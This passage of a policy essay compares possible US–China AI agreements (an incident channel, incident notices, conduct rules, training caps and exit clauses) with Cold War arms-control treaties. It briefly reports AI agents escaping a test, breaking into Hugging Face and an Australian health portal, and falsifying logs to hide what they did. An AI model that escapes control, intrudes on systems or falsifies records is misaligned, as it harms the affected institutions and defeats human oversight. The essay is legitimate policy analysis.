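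*China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) describes Beijing's own release, which also promised a dialogue and a channel but kept the term AI. The different names matter little, but separate accounts can hide real disagreements. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of Trump's visit to China that May and found that they used the same phrase to mean different things. The September announcement also left out most of what a working channel needs. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, pointed out that the White House did not give an opening date, define which incidents would justify a message or list what information the two sides would share.

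In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety but does not mention the channel. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safety measures. When a reporter asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz).

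The next day, Bessent described a further agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the summit includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how it would work.

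Neither side appears to have announced by then that the channel was open or that the November round had taken place. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before the summit that the two governments would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, so they may regard the summit as that round.

All these understandings are political commitments. The US and Chinese armed forces may soon produce a firmer one. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication, and their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The memorandum's title would not settle whether it was legally binding, since some memorandums are, including the 1963 US–Soviet one that set up the hotline.

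For now, much depends on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi, and Trump has about two years left in office. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### Four measures and the agreements they resemble

Governments could agree on an incident channel, a duty to notify each other, rules of conduct or limits on training, the computing-heavy process that produces an AI model. The table compares these measures with earlier agreements. It lists notices of incidents and notices of training runs separately because governments have very different reasons to send them.

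| Measure | Closest earlier agreement | Helps the side that complies | Rival could check | Needs Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes, with test messages | No |
| Notice of incidents | Accident Measures, 1971 | Often | Sometimes, if it was the victim | Probably |
| Notice of large training runs | Launch notifications, 1988 | Little | Not without access | Probably |
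| Rules of conduct | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Only if the rival complies too | Rarely | Not for the armed forces |
| Limits on training | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Only if the rival complies too | Not without access | Almost certainly |

An incident channel has most of the features that helped the hotline last. It costs little, limits nothing, and can be set up by a president alone. Suppose an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. To Beijing, this would look like an attack from American servers. Washington would want a quick and credible way to explain that it was an accident and that the company was stopping the agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives a similar hospital example in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

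Nine weeks after the September announcement, neither government appeared to have said who would answer messages on the AI channel. The hotline, by contrast, was open and staffed ten weeks after its signing. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant whom VOA interviewed, thinks the AI channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. He expects its durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

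A duty to report incidents would go further. The 1971 accident measures agreement required immediate notice of an unexplained nuclear incident, but the armed forces involved were likely to know about it first. With AI, a company would probably know first, if anyone did. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A government relying on the company for this information could not have given prompt notice.

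Triolo therefore argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other country. Trust is also a bigger problem than it is with missile launches, because a government whose spies are caught in a foreign network could use the channel to claim the intrusion was an AI accident.

The main attraction of the 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches was that it made a launch less likely to be mistaken for an attack. Notice of large AI training runs would lack that attraction, because nobody is likely to mistake a training run for an attack and the rival may not see it at all. A competitor would mostly learn from the notice how far ahead or behind it was. In this respect, the notice would be more like the New START data exchanges, which both governments stopped in 2023, than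 the launch notices they kept.

Rules of conduct for AI could follow two earlier agreements. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities restricts interference with command and control networks, and a similar rule could forbid either country from letting its AI agents enter the other's nuclear command systems. The Shenzhen understanding on human control is closer in purpose to the Incidents at Sea agreement, since both are meant to stop a fast-moving encounter from becoming a war.

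But while a naval crew can film a Russian ship aiming its guns, an American officer has no way to see whether a Chinese commander made a decision or just approved what a machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on its recommendations. Without a definition of "involved" or a yearly meeting to discuss complaints, this understanding could, like the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, stay in place because nobody can tell whether anyone is keeping it.

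The existing US–China meetings on safety at sea offer a little encouragement, because they show that technical meetings between the two countries can recover, but they did not take place for twenty months when relations were bad. They stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They have taken place twice a year since, most recently in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

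Limits on training have the weakest prospects. Like the ABM Treaty, they would stop the leading country from building something its president wants. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said the day after the summit, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A training limit would also have to deal with third countries and would require more openness than either government now allows.

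### Where the comparison fails

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they limited, but private companies train the leading American models. A president who agreed to a limit would have to make those companies obey it, which would almost certainly require legislation. Needing legislation would make a limit harder to agree to, but it might also help the limit last. A new president cannot repeal a statute alone, so the domestic rules could stay in force after the international agreement ended. None of the nuclear treaties offers a good test of this.

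Software is also harder to count than missiles. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. Most proposals therefore limit the computing used in training, which depends on chips that inspectors can count. The total is roughly

*C = N × s × u × t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed they achieve in practice and *t* the time in seconds. With invented but plausible figures, 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed would reach a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An inspector who has counted the chips knows how soon the owner could break the limit. It is much harder to tell whether those chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

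In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty could be made no harder than what nuclear negotiators had managed. That preparation would include developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways of detecting secret AI training or secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, need little cooperation from the suspected country, while others need on-site inspectors or special features in the chips. There are ways to evade all ten.

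Two studies from 2025 are both conditionally hopeful. Scher and Thiergart found that many of the best technical solutions did not yet exist, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, from chip security features to whistleblower protection, but warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test much of the technology. The nuclear record suggests caution about relying on access, because Russia closed its missile bases to American inspectors when relations collapsed. Chips that report on themselves would be less vulnerable to such a decision, though a government could still disconnect them.

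AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how fast it changes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The Senate took more than eight months to approve New START after Obama signed it. A country could therefore be ahead when it agrees to a treaty and behind before the treaty takes effect. Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit on computing, since developers could get more capable models from the same amount.

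Finally, other countries may catch up, and it isn't always clear whose capability a data centre should count towards. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Unlike a missile silo in Siberia, which counted against Russia, a data centre in a third country could train models for anyone who paid. A limit covering only American and Chinese territory would therefore leave an obvious gap.

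### How an AI accord should end

Most proposals for limiting AI focus on the limits and include little about how they would end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set a general condition for ending the whole treaty, such as achieving its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover one country leaving early. Having no end condition makes sense for a ban on biological weapons, because nobody expects those weapons to become safe. Limits on AI are different because most of their supporters want the technology's benefits once they think it is safe enough.

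His proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing used in training, and that some countries outside the agreement could eventually catch up. The cap would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and wider damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap for two more or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it.

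The idea of settling the details later comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding cuts. Finke reverses the order by setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. He found problems with simpler tests for lifting them. A period without serious AI incidents, for instance, would be easy to check but would not show that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted the cap to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

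He bases the notice period on how fast an outsider might catch up. If an outside country acquired enough chips and began to build a data centre, the members would want to be free of the agreement before it finished. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. A study of 86 international agreements found that most had longer notice periods.

Six months was the notice period under the ABM Treaty, and little changed in either country's missile forces while it ran. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system can complete half the time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), estimated that this doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow during six months' notice by a factor of

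*2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8*

so a system that could manage four-hour tasks on the day of notice would manage tasks of about eleven hours on the day of exit. This is an illustration of how long six months is in AI, not a forecast. A cap that worked would slow the growth, and the recent rate may not last anyway. Under Finke's four months the factor would be 2.

A shorter notice period, though, gives the other members less time to bargain with a country that wants to leave, and such bargaining has sometimes worked. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed its decision before the notice ran out, though it left for good ten years later. The departing country can also use the notice period to prepare. Sixteen days after the United States left the INF Treaty, the Pentagon tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

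The weakest part of Finke's plan is that the cap would end unless the parties agreed to extend it. New START had the same design. A cap could instead renew automatically unless a party objected, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty does, but governments and companies that hoped to profit from AI might then refuse to accept it. Finke also warns that developers who expect a limit to expire could spend its last years preparing to rush ahead once it ends.

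A five-year term would also include at least one presidential inauguration. Biden had 16 days after taking office to extend New START before it expired. Negotiators could avoid such a short deadline by setting the expiry date at least a year after an inauguration.

If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited warships and barred countries from leaving for about fourteen years. It kept the main naval powers in for a while, but Japan gave notice in 1934, as soon as it practically could, and the treaty ended two years later. Russia's suspension of New START shows that a government can stop carrying out a treaty without withdrawing from it. A ban on withdrawal may therefore lead to violations instead of compliance, a danger Finke recognises.

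The Paris climate agreement takes a middle course. It barred withdrawal for the first three years and requires a year's notice after that. These terms delayed Trump's first exit until November 2020. Biden rejoined within months and didn't need the Senate's approval, because Obama had joined by executive agreement. Trump then left again. An AI accord in this form would be easy to rejoin after a hostile president left it, but it would also be easy for the next president to leave.

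### A modest accord or a stronger one

Supporters of a modest accord can point to past AI incidents. VOA reports that, besides the Hugging Face attack, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Rivals could dangerously misunderstand such incidents, and a channel between the two governments could be ready before the next American presidential handover in January 2029. It would not require either country to give up any lead it has. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. A channel would also give officials on both sides practice in working together, which a stronger agreement would need.

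The best argument for a stronger accord is that a channel lets governments report an accident but doesn't prevent it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence far smarter than they are. If he is right, a message to Beijing after humans had lost control would do little good. A limit might also be valuable even if it failed, as the INF Treaty did. Five years of slower AI development could give researchers time to make later systems safer, even if the next president let the limit expire.

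A serious objection to that comparison is that the INF missiles stayed destroyed after the treaty ended, whereas a cap on training would leave the chips and data centres in place. When the cap ended, companies could return to full speed almost immediately, using methods improved over the previous five years. A short-lived cap is worth having only if safety research gains more from the delay than the companies do, and nobody knows whether it would.

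The choice between an AI incident channel and an agreement to limit training depends on whether the greater danger is a war over a misunderstood incident or the AI systems themselves. The history of arms control doesn't show which danger is greater. Missile launch notices had their own agreement and continued after Russia suspended New START. Governments that want both AI accords should therefore give the incident channel its own text and staff, so that it can keep working if a later agreement to limit training collapses.
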